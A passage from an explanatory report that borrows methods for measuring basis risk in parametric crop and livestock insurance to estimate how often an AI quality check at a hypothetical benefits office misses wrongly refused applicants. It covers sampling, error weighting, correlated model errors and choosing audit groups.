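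Many analysts use the correlation between payments and losses instead. Morsink and colleagues object that correlation gives misses and false alarms equal weight. In a hypothetical dry district, 20 years in 100 bring a loss, and the policy pays in ten of those 20 and in no others. In a wetter district, only ten years in 100 bring a loss, and the policy pays in all ten and also in ten years without a loss. The correlation is 0.67 in both districts, but farmers go unpaid in half of the loss years in the dry district and in none of them in the wetter one.

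*Expectiles as basis risk-optimal payment schemes in parametric insurance* points out that a high correlation between payments and losses also does not mean that the two are close. A policy that always paid a tenth of the loss would have a perfect correlation but leave every customer to bear the other nine tenths.

### The benefits office

Suppose the benefits auditor has data for 100 branch-months (one branch for one month), each with 1,000 cases. The office wrongly refused 2,000 of the 100,000 applicants. The quality check reached its 3 per cent trigger in ten branch-months, and 600 of the wrongly refused applicants were in those ten.

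| | Trigger did not fire | Trigger fired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not wrongly refused | 88,600 | 9,400 | 98,000 |
| Wrongly refused | 1,400 | 600 | 2,000 |
| Total | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The rate of wrongful refusal was 6 per cent where the trigger fired and about 1.6 per cent elsewhere, so a deployer could fairly say that the check picks out branches where the rate is almost four times as high. The check is informative in Clarke's sense, because r is 1.4 per cent and would have been 1.8 per cent with a random trigger.

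The trigger still misses 1,400 of the 2,000 harmed applicants, or 70 per cent. The harm rate is lower where it did not fire, but those branch-months contain nine times as many cases. A random trigger would have missed 90 per cent, so this one is three times as likely to fire for a wrongly refused applicant as for an average one. It is therefore useful for deciding where to look first, but a poor basis for telling applicants in the other branch-months that they were treated properly.

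Overall agreement is as misleading here as in India. The trigger was correct for 89.2 per cent of applicants, but a trigger that never fired would have been correct for 98 per cent. Overall agreement also gives a false alarm as much weight as a miss. Most false alarms at the benefits office do little harm, since an approved applicant probably notices nothing and a correctly refused one has her file read again. A miss, however, can leave someone without money for rent.

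Recent work on insurance gives the two errors different weights. *Expectiles as basis risk-optimal payment schemes in parametric insurance* multiplies any underpayment by a weight between 0 and 1, multiplies any overpayment by one minus that weight, and squares the result. With a weight of 0.75 on underpayment, a shortfall counts nine times as much as an overpayment of the same size. According to the paper, the weight is likely to be at least one half, because customers mind overpayments less and the short-term cost of overpaying falls mainly on the insurer.

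*Optimal basis risk weighting in expectile-based parametric insurance* chooses the weight that would leave the customer best off, given the premium and her dislike of risk, though in some cases no best weight exists. *NatPar* uses separate curves for shortfalls and overpayments to show how often each exceeds a given size. Its pricing method can also make the penalty grow faster for one kind of error than for the other.

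An auditor can more simply report both error counts and work out how heavily misses must be weighted against false alarms to justify the trigger. Compared with never intervening, the benefits trigger reaches 600 more harmed applicants and causes 9,400 false alarms. On these counts, the trigger is worth having if a missed wrongful refusal is at least 16 times as bad as a false alarm. Many people would accept that ratio, given how each error affects an applicant. Because the deployer pays for false alarms while applicants suffer the misses, the deployer should not choose the weight alone.

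### Estimating the miss rate by random case review

In practice, the auditor doesn't know that the trigger missed 1,400 applicants, and has to review some of the 90,000 cases from branch-months where it didn't fire. The office knows almost nothing about those cases because its staff reread refusals only where the trigger fired.

Lawyers face a similar problem when they search millions of documents for those relevant to a lawsuit. They cannot read every document, so they draw random samples from those the search returned and those it did not. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, studies how to estimate the share of relevant documents that a search found. The miss rate is 100 per cent minus that share.

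For the benefits office, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The auditor draws 2,000 cases at random from the 90,000 where the trigger did not fire.
2. Reviewers find that the office wrongly refused 31 of those applicants.
3. Each sampled case stands for 45 others like it (90,000 ÷ 2,000), including itself, so the estimate for the whole group is 31 × 45 = 1,395 wrongful refusals.
4. Adding the 600 from the branch-months where the trigger fired gives 1,995, and the estimated miss rate is 1,395 ÷ 1,995, or 70 per cent.

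Another random sample would have produced a slightly different number. By the usual approximation, a count of 31 is consistent with an expected count of about 20 to 42. The same calculation with those two numbers gives a miss rate between roughly 60 and 76 per cent. This range is too wide to show a small improvement from one year to the next, but even at the low end, the check misses most harmed applicants.

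The usual approximation assumes that errors are symmetrical, which isn't true when a sample contains few harms. Webber applied it to one system in a 2009 evaluation of legal search tools and got an upper limit of 107 per cent for the share of relevant documents found. He recommends a method that estimates a range of plausible totals for each part of the collection and then simulates the share found. For the benefits office, his method gives almost the same range, about 62 to 76 per cent, because 31 harms are enough for the simpler approximation to work reasonably well.

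If the auditor reviewed only 100 cases where the trigger did not fire, there would be about a one in five chance of finding no wrongful refusals, and the estimated miss rate would then be zero. Webber warns that this gives people who evaluate their own searches a reason to sample less, since a smaller sample is less likely to reveal what they missed. Reporting an interval removes much of the benefit of sampling less. Even if none of the 100 cases was a wrongful refusal, the true harm rate could plausibly be as high as 3 per cent, which would mean 2,700 missed applicants and a miss rate of 82 per cent. The auditor should also fix the sample size before the review starts.

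The estimate can be misleading even when the sample contains some harms. In one of Webber's examples, a search had found 25 per cent of the relevant documents, but estimates from samples of 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents averaged 31 per cent. The miss rate would then appear to be 69 per cent instead of 75.

The auditor should spend most of the reviewing effort where the trigger did not fire. Webber found that putting about 80 per cent of the sample there gave reasonably narrow intervals across the searches he simulated. The auditor should still check some cases where the trigger did fire, because the figure of 600 depends on branch staff finding fault with their own refusals.

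The benefits auditor can also make better use of the same 2,000 reviews by leaving out approved applications, which cannot contain a wrongful refusal. Suppose one case in five ends in a refusal. The 1,400 missed applicants would be among 18,000 refusals, and a random sample of 2,000 refusals would include about 156 of these applicants. The interval for the miss rate would narrow to roughly 67 to 73 per cent.

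Deployers may prefer to report elusion, a different figure from the same review. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) explains that legal searchers use this term for the share of relevant items among those the search did not flag. At the benefits office, elusion is 1.6 per cent, the share of applicants wrongly refused at branches where the trigger did not fire. It measures how likely an applicant at a passing branch is to be wrongly refused. Elusion will nearly always be low when the harm is rare, even if the trigger misses most of it, so it cannot replace the miss rate.

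### What the reviewers must be able to see

The calculation assumes that reviewers can recognise a wrongful refusal. If they read only the file that the quality check used, they will repeat its mistakes, such as passing a refusal when the file lacks a payslip that nobody requested. Reviewers need permission to contact applicants, request missing documents and check the benefit rules that applied on the date of the decision.

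Overlooking some harm does not bias the miss rate if reviewers overlook the same share everywhere. If they found only half of the wrongful refusals, they would count 300 where the trigger fired and estimate 700 elsewhere, and the miss rate would still be 70 per cent. But cases with missing evidence also pass the quality check, so they are likely to be concentrated where the trigger did not fire. If reviewers found all 600 wrongful refusals where it fired and only half of the 1,400 elsewhere, the estimate would fall to 54 per cent. Reviewers should also not know whether the trigger fired for a case, since they might look harder in branches where it did and bias the estimate in the same way.

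False positives, where a sound decision is wrongly judged harmful, distort the measured rate of harm more when harm is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that when AI models label online content, false positives cause most of the error in the measured rate of rare violations. Suppose the benefits reviewers recognise 80 per cent of wrongful refusals but also wrongly judge 1 per cent of sound decisions to be harmful. In the sample of 2,000, they would report about 45 wrongful refusals, about 20 of them mistakenly.

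An auditor who knows these error rates can correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It needs the reviewers' sensitivity, the share of real harms they recognise, and their specificity, the share of sound cases they pass:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The measured rate is 45 in 2,000, or 2.25 per cent, so the corrected rate is (0.0225 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.99 − 1), or about 1.6 per cent. To find the two error rates, the auditor needs cases with reliable answers, for example from a panel that interviews the applicants and sees all the documents.

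The same correction allows an AI model to do some of the reviewing, which makes larger samples practical, but it works badly if the model is a weak reviewer. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the result becomes unstable when the formula's denominator is small. With a sensitivity of 20 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent, the formula divides by 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes an error of ten percentage points in the corrected rate.

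A sensitivity that low is realistic. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that checked deployed transaction agents and found that it recognised only about a fifth of the defect patterns. In one setting, the judge reported no defects. No formula can recover the true rate from that zero, and the paper concludes that only independent data from human reviewers can set a limit on it. Other AI reviewers may do much better, but the auditor has to measure that on cases from the benefits office.

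The auditor also needs a complete list of cases and must draw the sample from it, because a deployer who chooses the files can leave out unfavourable ones. Reviewers will still be unable to reach some applicants. Leaving these applicants out assumes that they were wrongly refused as often as everyone else, which is doubtful if some lost their home or phone because of a wrongful refusal. If reviewers reached 1,800 of the 2,000 applicants and found 28 wrongful refusals, the auditor could check how much this assumption matters by supposing that the office had also wrongly refused a tenth of the other 200. That would bring the total to 48 and the miss rate to 78 per cent.

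## Finding out whether a better metric would help

An auditor who learns that a metric misses 70 per cent of harmed applicants will probably want a better metric. A better one would help if the current metric is inaccurate for some branches, but not if it is accurate for every branch and most of the harmed applicants are scattered across branches that treat nearly everyone properly.

Insurers have the same two problems. Design error is the difference between the index and the true group average, and a better index can reduce it. Malawi's outdated maize setting caused this kind of error. Individual loss is the part of a person's loss that departs from the group average, and no index for the group can detect it. Chiu (2019), in *Economics of Contract Quality*, gives the examples of small fires and livestock eating crops, and warns that a good index is unlikely where such losses make up most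 of the damage.

### Splitting the gap between loss and index

Jensen, Barrett and Mude (2014), in *Basis Risk and the Welfare Gains from Index Insurance*, show how to measure the two parts separately. Suppose a herder loses 40 per cent of her animals in a season when the average loss in her area is 25 per cent and the index predicts 18 per cent. The index is 22 points too low for her. Seven of those points are design error (25 − 18) and 15 are individual loss (40 − 25). The same sum works in any season:

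own loss − index = (group average − index) + (own loss − group average)

Basis risk concerns how much this gap varies over time, so Jensen and colleagues take its variance, the average squared distance from its mean. The variance of a sum has three terms:

variance of (own loss − index) = variance of (group average − index) + variance of (own loss − group average) + 2 × covariance of (group average − index) and (own loss − group average)

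The variance of (group average − index) is the risk from design error, which would be zero if the index always equalled the group average. The variance of (own loss − group average) is the risk from individual losses. It stays the same whatever index the insurer uses and changes only if the insurer draws the groups differently.

The covariance shows whether the two errors tend to coincide. It is positive for a herder who does worse than her neighbours in the seasons when the index understates everyone's losses, so one error adds to the other. It is negative if the errors tend to offset each other. Across a whole group the covariances cancel out, because the members' departures from the group average add up to zero in every season. An auditor studying a group rather than one person can therefore compare just the other two terms.

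Variance does not measure a constant error. An index that is seven points too low every season has no design risk by this formula, though it may never reach its trigger. An auditor should therefore also check whether the metric is too low or too high on average.

The group average is a sensible benchmark for a perfect index, but by some measures another index does slightly better. In *Optimal index insurance and basis risk decomposition*, Stigler and Lobell (2021) measured how much of the variation in each field's maize yield an index could explain. In one Kenyan zone of 200 fields, they averaged random samples of ten fields, and about half of these averages explained more than the average of all 200. The best possible index gives each field its own weight. They do not necessarily recommend it, because the insurer would have to measure every field and some weights could be negative. Across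 798 Kenyan wards, the country's smallest administrative areas, the best index explained 52 per cent of the variation and the plain average 51 per cent, so the average is usually good enough.

### Livestock insurance in northern Kenya

Jensen and colleagues applied their method to insurance for herders in Marsabit, a dry region of northern Kenya, where sales began in January 2010. Satellites measure how green the vegetation is, and a formula based on past herd losses converts this into a predicted livestock mortality rate for each division of the region. The policy pays for predicted mortality above 15 per cent, so a prediction of 25 per cent brings a payment of 10 per cent of the insured value.

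This was close to a best case for index insurance. The designers had used household records to minimise basis risk, and drought caused 47 per cent of the livestock deaths in the survey. The researchers compared the index with the losses of 736 households over eight half-yearly seasons. They calculated how full cover would have affected every household, including those that had not bought a policy.

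The published version, *Index Insurance Quality and Basis Risk* (2016), reports that the insurance removed an average of 63 per cent of the shared risk from severe losses but left households with an average of 69 per cent of their total risk from such losses.

Both results hold because shared losses were a small part of the total. The working paper measures risk by squaring the amount by which mortality exceeds 15 per cent. On this measure, seasons in which a division's average mortality passed 15 per cent accounted for about 20 per cent of households' risk from severe losses. Removing 63 per cent of that share would cut the total by about 13 per cent.

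Households did better than that, with a reduction of about 31 per cent, partly because of errors in the index. In some seasons it predicted heavy losses when the division's average loss was below 15 per cent, and some households that received money had lost many animals. The 31 per cent appears to be an average of each household's percentage reduction. Average risk across all households fell by less, from 3.64 to 2.90 on the paper's scale, or about 20 per cent.

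Even an index that measured the division's average loss perfectly would have missed about 49 per cent of severe household losses. Those losses occurred in seasons when the average was below 15 per cent, so the index would have paid nothing.

Households kept between 62 and 77 per cent of their risk, depending on the division. Shared severe losses made up about 28 per cent of households' risk in Central/Gadamoji but only about 3 per cent in Loiyangalani, so even a perfect index could have covered little of their risk there. The index removed 79 per cent of the shared risk in Laisamis and 43 per cent in Loiyangalani. These percentages are rough, because only ten of the 32 combinations of division and season had average losses above 15 per cent, and three of the four divisions had just two each.

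The sample also probably underrepresents severe losses, according to Jensen and colleagues. Of the 924 households first surveyed, 832 took part in all four annual rounds. The researchers then removed 96 that had no animals at some point, because a household without animals has no mortality rate. These 96 had owned about a fifth as much livestock on average as the households that stayed in the analysis, and some may have lost their last animals in a drought. Nobody knows how removing them affected the split between shared and individual losses, since they may have lost their herds along with their neighbours or alone.

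### The same calculation at the benefits office

Each applicant's loss is 1 if the benefits office wrongly refused them and 0 otherwise. The group average is the share of wrongly refused applicants in a branch-month, and the index is the failure rate from the quality check. Suppose the harm rate was 6 per cent in each of the ten branch-months where the trigger fired and about 1.56 per cent in each of the other 90.

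1. The overall harm rate is 2 per cent, so the variance in who is harmed is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196.
2. The variance between branch-months is 0.1 × (0.06 − 0.02)² + 0.9 × (0.0156 − 0.02)², or about 0.00018.
3. Dividing the second number by the first gives about 0.9 per cent.

Differences between branch-months therefore account for less than 1% of the variance in who is harmed. The rest comes from differences between applicants in the same branch-month.

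Suppose the auditor replaces the quality check with a perfect metric that equals each branch-month's true harm rate. With the trigger still at 3 per cent, it fires in the same ten branch-months and misses the same 1,400 applicants, so the miss rate remains 70 per cent. Lowering the trigger to 1.5 per cent would make it fire everywhere. Staff would then find every wrongful refusal, but only by rereading every refusal in the office, which they could do without a metric.

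Merlo, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *An Original Stepwise Multilevel Logistic Regression Analysis of Discriminatory Accuracy*, argue that a difference between group averages means little until the researcher also knows how much of the variation between individuals lies between the groups. They were writing about neighbourhoods and health, but the same caution applies to treating the gap between 6 per cent and 1.56 per cent as strong evidence that the branch matters.

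### Why a small share can mislead

A better metric might still be useful despite the 0.9 per cent share, because this share is almost always small when a harm is rare and either happens or does not. Medical researchers call the share the intracluster correlation. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, note that for yes-or-no outcomes the variance between groups depends on how common the outcome is overall.

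The share cannot exceed (m − p) ÷ (1 − p), where p is the overall harm rate and m is the highest rate in any branch-month. The benefits office refuses one case in five. If it does so in every branch-month, m is at most 20 per cent and the share is at most about 18 per cent. The office would reach that limit only if every refusal was wrong at some branches and the other branches made no mistakes.

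In practice the share is usually much lower. *In cluster randomised trials with binary outcomes* (Chatfield and Farewell, 2019) suggests that it is plausibly no larger than the overall rate of the outcome, which would be 2 per cent here. This limit is only a rough guide, because the share often exceeds it in hospital data, but the share still tends to be small when the outcome is rare. In *Intraclass correlation coefficients in the Brazilian network for surveillance*, 0.3 per cent of women had a uterine rupture, and the share of variance between hospitals was 0.5 per cent. For severe pre-eclampsia, which 51 per cent had, the share was 23 per cent. One group of causes of bleeding after birth had a rate of 11 per cent and a share of 37 per cent.

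A small share can be misleading, as a second version of the benefits office example shows. Suppose the same 2,000 wrongful refusals occurred in just 20 branch-months, 100 in each, and none occurred in the other 80. The quality check again fires in ten branch-months, but only six of them are among the 20 bad ones. It finds 600 harmed applicants and misses 1,400, as before.

| | Harm spread across branches | Harm concentrated in some branches |
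|---|---|---|
| True harm rates | 6% in 10 branch-months, about 1.56% in 90 | 10% in 20 branch-months, 0% in 80 |
| Miss rate of the quality check | 70% | 70% |
| Share of variance between branch-months | 0.9% | 8.2% |
| Miss rate of a perfect metric | 70% | 0% |

When the harm is concentrated, a perfect metric would find every harmed applicant, even though 92 per cent of the variance still lies within branch-months. It would fire in 20 branch-months instead of ten, so staff would have to reread twice as many refusals. If they had time for only ten branch-months, they would find 1,000 of the 2,000 harmed applicants, and the miss rate would fall from 70 to 50 per cent.

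The quality check has the same miss rate and the same number of false alarms in both versions, so an auditor cannot tell them apart using the previous section's table of outcomes. The variance share differs, but an auditor who saw only 8.2 per cent could easily dismiss the metric as hopeless. The miss rate of a perfect metric is clearer because it counts harmed people directly.

Merlo and colleagues use a different measure, which does not shrink in this way when harm is rare. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmed applicant comes from a branch-month with a higher harm rate than a randomly chosen unharmed applicant does, counting a tie as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The benefits office scores about 0.60 when the harm is spread out and 0.91 when it is concentrated. In Merlo and colleagues' data on 43,291 patients in Malmö, Sweden, adding the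 neighbourhood to age, sex and income hardly improved predictions of who used psychiatric drugs, but it raised the score for predicting who visited a private doctor from 0.60 to about 0.90.

### Finding the true rates

For this comparison, the auditor needs the true harm rate of each branch-month, and a small sample from each will not provide it. Reading 20 cases in each of the 100 branch-months would take 2,000 reviews. But where the true harm rate is 1.56 per cent, about one sample in four would contain a wrongful refusal by chance, and one wrongful refusal in 20 cases looks like a harm rate of 5 per cent. The branches would seem to differ far more than they do, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the quality check had missed bad branches.

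It is better to use the same 2,000 reviews to study a few branch-months thoroughly. Reviewers could read all 200 refusals in each of ten branch-months, chosen at random from the 90 where the trigger did not fire. If the harm is spread out, they will find about 16 wrongful refusals in each branch-month. If it is concentrated, they will probably find 100 in each of one or two branch-months and none in the rest. Real results will fall between these extremes, and ten branch-months give only a rough estimate of the variation. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* notes that estimates of the intracluster correlation are often very imprecise, especially with few groups. This review also cannot replace the random sample used to estimate the miss rate, because one unusually bad branch-month could greatly change the total.

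A short record can also make losses look more shared than they are. Stigler and Lobell had only four years of yields, and with so few observations the best index will appear to explain at least a third of the variation even if the fields have nothing in common. Their estimate of 52 per cent is therefore probably too high. An auditor who follows a fixed set of branches for only a few months should be just as cautious about an apparent common pattern.

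### Repair or regroup

Stigler and Lobell use the split to give insurers a rule. A better index is worth looking for if the best possible one would explain much of the variation in a zone. If it would explain little, the insurer should look for more uniform zones, which will probably be smaller.

For an auditor of a rare harm, the rule works better with miss rates:

- If a perfect metric would miss far fewer people than the current one for a similar number of interventions, design error is the main problem and the auditor should repair the metric.
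- If a perfect metric would miss nearly as many, the auditor should regroup the cases or examine individuals.

How much a better metric would help depends on the current metric as well as the limit. Among maize farmers in Kenya, simple weather and vegetation indices explained only about 11 per cent of the variation in yields, while the zone's average yield explained 51 per cent. Stigler and Lobell caution that better-designed indices would narrow this gap, as would weather data as detailed as their yield data. Still, an insurer there that uses rainfall has a lot to gain from switching to average yields, after which another index for the same zone would add almost nothing.

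How to repair a metric depends on the pattern of its errors. The livestock index in Marsabit consistently understated severe losses. In the ten worst cases, mortality averaged 26 per cent and the index averaged 18 per cent. Jensen and colleagues conclude that adjusting the formula could remove some of that error. Similarly, if a quality check finds about half of the wrongful refusals in every branch, the auditor can double its count. If it finds nearly all of them in some branches and almost none in others, adjusting the total won't help, and reviewers need better evidence, such as the documents that the AI system never requested.

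Replacing one metric with a very similar one is unlikely to achieve much. *Does the design matter?* (Atzberger, Carter and colleagues, 2016) compared four satellite indices for the same Kenyan livestock insurance and found correlations of 0.985 to 0.996 between them. The small differences affected how many households benefited, but all four indices measured the same vegetation and none could detect a loss confined to one herd. The benefits auditor should check whether a proposed metric picks out different branches from the current one before paying to introduce it.

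Regrouping can help when people share a risk that the current grouping doesn't capture. In Marsabit, shared losses accounted for 11 per cent of the variance in households' losses with the whole region as one group, 16 per cent with four divisions and 22 per cent with 16 smaller areas. An AI system's errors can also be concentrated in hidden groups. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) examined a system that detects enlarged hearts. Depending on the group, the system found 39 to 60 per cent of real cases when groups were based on recorded patient information, but 10 to 98 per cent when the researchers discovered the groups from the data.

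Smaller groups do not always help. For Kenyan maize, replacing counties with wards about a twenty-fifth of the size increased the most an index could explain from 48 to only 52 per cent. A deployer can also reduce the differences between groups without helping the people in them. In *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, Speicher, Heidari and Grgic-Hlaca (2018) divided an algorithm's unfairness into unfairness between groups and unfairness within them. They found that minimising only the unfairness between groups can increase both the unfairness within groups and the total.

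Sometimes no useful grouping exists. Jensen and colleagues tried to predict which Marsabit households would lose more animals than their neighbours, using location, herd size, income, savings, age and other characteristics. Together these explained about 3 per cent of the variation in individual losses, and the variation seemed almost entirely random. If wrongful refusals at the benefits office are equally hard to predict, someone will have to examine individual cases to find them.

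## Choosing groups when harm does not follow geography

Regrouping cases can help only if the harmed people share something the auditor can record. For farmers this is usually location, because neighbours get the same weather. Applicants at the same branch of the benefits office may have little else in common, so the auditor has to look for other groups.

### Why regions work for drought

A drought covers a wide area, so neighbouring farmers tend to lose their crops in the same year. Shenoy and Korb's *The Market Potential for Area–Yield Crop Insurance* estimates how far this effect extends for maize in Ghana, using district harvests from 2006 to 2011. Unusually good and bad yields coincided within about 27 kilometres. Beyond that distance, any common pattern was indistinguishable from random variation.

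This limits how large an insurance zone can usefully be. Rainfall insurance is estimated to leave about two thirds of the variation in yields uncovered. Insurance based on a zone's average yield covers more only if the zone is no more than about 34 kilometres across, an area with about 5,000 maize-growing households. In a zone 80 kilometres across, the average is almost no guide to the yield in any one place. Insurers still have a reason to prefer large zones, because a few farmers in a small one could collude to lower the average and collect a payment.

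### Where AI harm clusters

AI harm often depends on factors such as the user's language or the difficulty of the task, and rarely on geography. A system that reads one language badly will fail speakers of that language wherever they live, and a system that handles simple tasks well may fail most people who give it a hard one.

Harm can also depend on which product a person uses. Suppose an auditor asks five chatbots the same 100 questions about how to vote. One gets 40 wrong and the other four get 5 wrong each. The average error rate is 12 per cent, but a voter who uses only one chatbot faces a rate of either 5 or 40 per cent. To find such differences, the auditor has to record the product and model version for every case.

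When many organisations use one supplier, the same people may also be rejected repeatedly. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company whose software scores applicants on online games. Of the people who applied for ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4 per cent from all ten, more than chance would produce. The paper compared this with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. There, the number of applicants whom every employer rejected was close to what independent decisions would produce.

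The two datasets differ in other ways, such as the level of the jobs, so the shared supplier may not explain the whole contrast. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, even the most frequently rejected applicant got at least 52 recommendations. Some of the repeated rejections may also have been correct, because the study did not test whether the games predict who can do the job.

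Models from different suppliers tend to make the same mistakes, so using several suppliers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. This agreement was higher among more accurate models.

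Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen independently, the figure would have been about 0.3 per cent (0.75²⁰).

Later tests had similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some of the agreement in multiple-choice tests probably comes from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer would mislead people too.

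Comparing models in pairs can understate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. Based on the correlations between pairs, all 67 should have failed on about 2.3 per cent of the problems, but they all failed on 5.2 per cent. That 5.2 per cent is only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

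A fault in a model that every branch uses is like a drought that covers the whole country. Suppose an update to the AI system doubles the rate of wrongful refusals at every branch of the benefits office, from 2 to 4 per cent. A fixed trigger of 3 per cent would fire everywhere, provided the quality check detected the new errors, but a trigger that compares each branch with the others would not fire, because the branches would still look alike. To find such a fault, the auditor can compare decisions before and after the update, or run the same past cases through both versions.

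### A second model as a check

Correlated errors also matter when an auditor uses one AI model to review another's decisions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked pairs of models to judge the same statements and measured how often both accepted a false one. If the two models accept shares a and b of the false statements, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

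share that both accept = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

Suppose two models each accept 20 per cent of false statements. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same 9.8 per cent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this overlap to 8.2 per cent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving each model's error rate reduces it to 4.2 per cent.

The experiments, on 15 openly available models, gave a similar result. When the researchers read the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairs from different families had an average correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family. The share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and it rose slightly with another way of reading that activity. An auditor should therefore choose an AI reviewer more for its accuracy on benefits cases than for which company made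 it. If two models both misread irregular earnings, their agreement that a refusal was sound is weak evidence.

### Harm without a stable group

Some harm may not belong to any group that an auditor could define in advance. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) makes this argument about chatbots and writing assistants that adapt to each user. Two people of the same race and gender can read the same reply, and one may find it helpful while the other finds it alienating. A person might also enjoy recommendations for food from her own culture and later come to see them as stereotyping.

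If Cha is right, an audit that tests a chatbot without user history and averages the results by race or gender will miss such harm, because the chatbot behaves differently once it knows the user and the average combines people who disagree about what is harmful. Cha thinks training the chatbot to learn each user's preferences would not solve the problem fairly, because people whose preferences differ from the default would have to correct it more often and tell it more about themselves.

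This position paper does not measure how much harm group averages miss. It covers only harm that people notice and feel, and it sets aside slurs and open abuse, which most people agree are harmful. A wrongful refusal of benefits is different because whether it was wrong depends on the benefit rules, whatever the applicant thinks of it. The paper's argument would apply better if the benefits office offered a chatbot that remembered applicants and adjusted its tone to them. The auditor would then need reports from individual users to find the harm they felt.

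### Regrouping the benefits cases

Suppose the auditor re-examines the 2,000 wrongful refusals and finds that 1,200 of them were among the 4,000 applicants with irregular earnings, such as seasonal workers and drivers paid by the trip. The office wrongly refused 30 per cent of this group and about 0.8 per cent of everyone else. The auditor adopts a new trigger under which staff at every branch reread this group's refusals.

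| | Trigger by branch-month | Trigger for irregular earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants for whom it fires | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Harmed applicants it finds | 600 | 1,200 |
| Harmed applicants it misses | 1,400 | 800 |
| Miss rate | 70% | 40% |
| False alarms | 9,400 | 2,800 |
| Share of variance between groups | 0.9% | 17% |

The new trigger makes fewer errors of both kinds, and it costs less because it fires for fewer than half as many people. By the same formula as before, differences between groups now account for about 17 per cent of the variance in harm. Most of the variance is still within groups, because 70 per cent of applicants with irregular earnings were not harmed and 800 other people were.

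The office could use both triggers. If the branch trigger still fires for 10 per cent of the remaining applicants and for 30 per cent of the harmed ones, it will find another 240 harmed people. The combined miss rate would be 28 per cent, and the triggers would fire for 13,600 applicants.

A group trigger works only if the metric can detect the group's harm. If the true rate of wrongful refusals is 30 per cent, the quality check must catch at least a tenth of them to reach the 3 per cent trigger, leaving aside its other failures. It may not, because it overlooks refusals caused by missing payslips, which these applicants are especially likely to lack. The auditor should therefore set the trigger using a random review of cases from this group.

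### How small a group can be

The auditor may also want to know which branches treat these applicants worst. With 4,000 of them spread over 100 branch-months, each branch-month has about 40. Even if reviewers read every file, the month's result partly reflects chance. The usual measure of this is the standard error, the typical distance between an observed rate and the underlying one. For a 30 per cent harm rate among 40 people it is

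√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.072

or about 7 percentage points. A branch with an underlying rate of 30 per cent could easily show anything from 16 to 44 per cent in a given month. With all 4,000 applicants together, the standard error is only 0.7 points.

Small groups also make false alarms more likely. Suppose the underlying harm rate is 2 per cent and the trigger is set at 3 per cent. In a group of 1,000, the trigger will fire by chance in about 2 per cent of months. In a group of 40, two wrongful refusals are enough to set it off, which will happen in about 19 per cent of months.

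The auditor can combine several months or several branches to reduce the noise. Three months of data from one branch would cut the standard error from about 7 points to 4, but an applicant refused in January might then wait until April for anyone to notice. Combining branches loses nothing if the AI system misreads irregular earnings the same way everywhere, but it hides the problem if caseworkers at a few branches are at fault.

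Insurers face much the same choice when they draw zones. A zone should be no larger than the area where farmers tend to suffer losses together. Likewise, an audit group should include only people exposed to the same cause of harm. Insurers like large groups mainly because they are hard to manipulate, while auditors like them partly because their metrics are less noisy.

Shenoy and Korb also suggest drawing a zone around each small area, because a fixed zone's average serves the farms at its edge worst. Zones of about 7,000 households drawn this way would do as well as fixed zones of 5,000. Similarly, an auditor could compare each applicant with the few hundred whose circumstances are most alike, instead of relying on a fixed category such as "self-employed".

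Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) describe in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* how their audit firm grades a system by its worst result. Their example uses published results for an old version of GPT-4, which revealed email addresses in 0, 51 or 84 per cent of trials, depending on how many examples of such leaks the prompt contained. An average of 45 per cent would hide both the model's resistance to a plain request and its frequent leaks when the prompt contained examples. They also calculate the rate separately for each type of personal data, so that the average does not hide a badly protected type.

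Judging by the worst result is sensible when each result comes from many trials. With small groups, the worst result is mostly due to chance. If the 40 applicants with irregular earnings in each of the 100 branch-months all faced a 30 per cent risk of harm, the worst branch-month would still typically show a harm rate of about 48 per cent. Before grading a branch on such a figure, the auditor should set a minimum group size and check the result against new cases.

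Using one metric for everyone also introduces bias. *Federated Learning for the Design of Parametric Insurance Indices* (Niakh, 2026) studies how to fit a single weather index to the losses of many solar farms. Simple averaging favours farms with stable local weather, whose losses are more predictable, although these farms need protection least. Similarly, a quality check that the benefits office tuned on all its applicants could work best for people with steady salaries.

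### Searching for unknown groups

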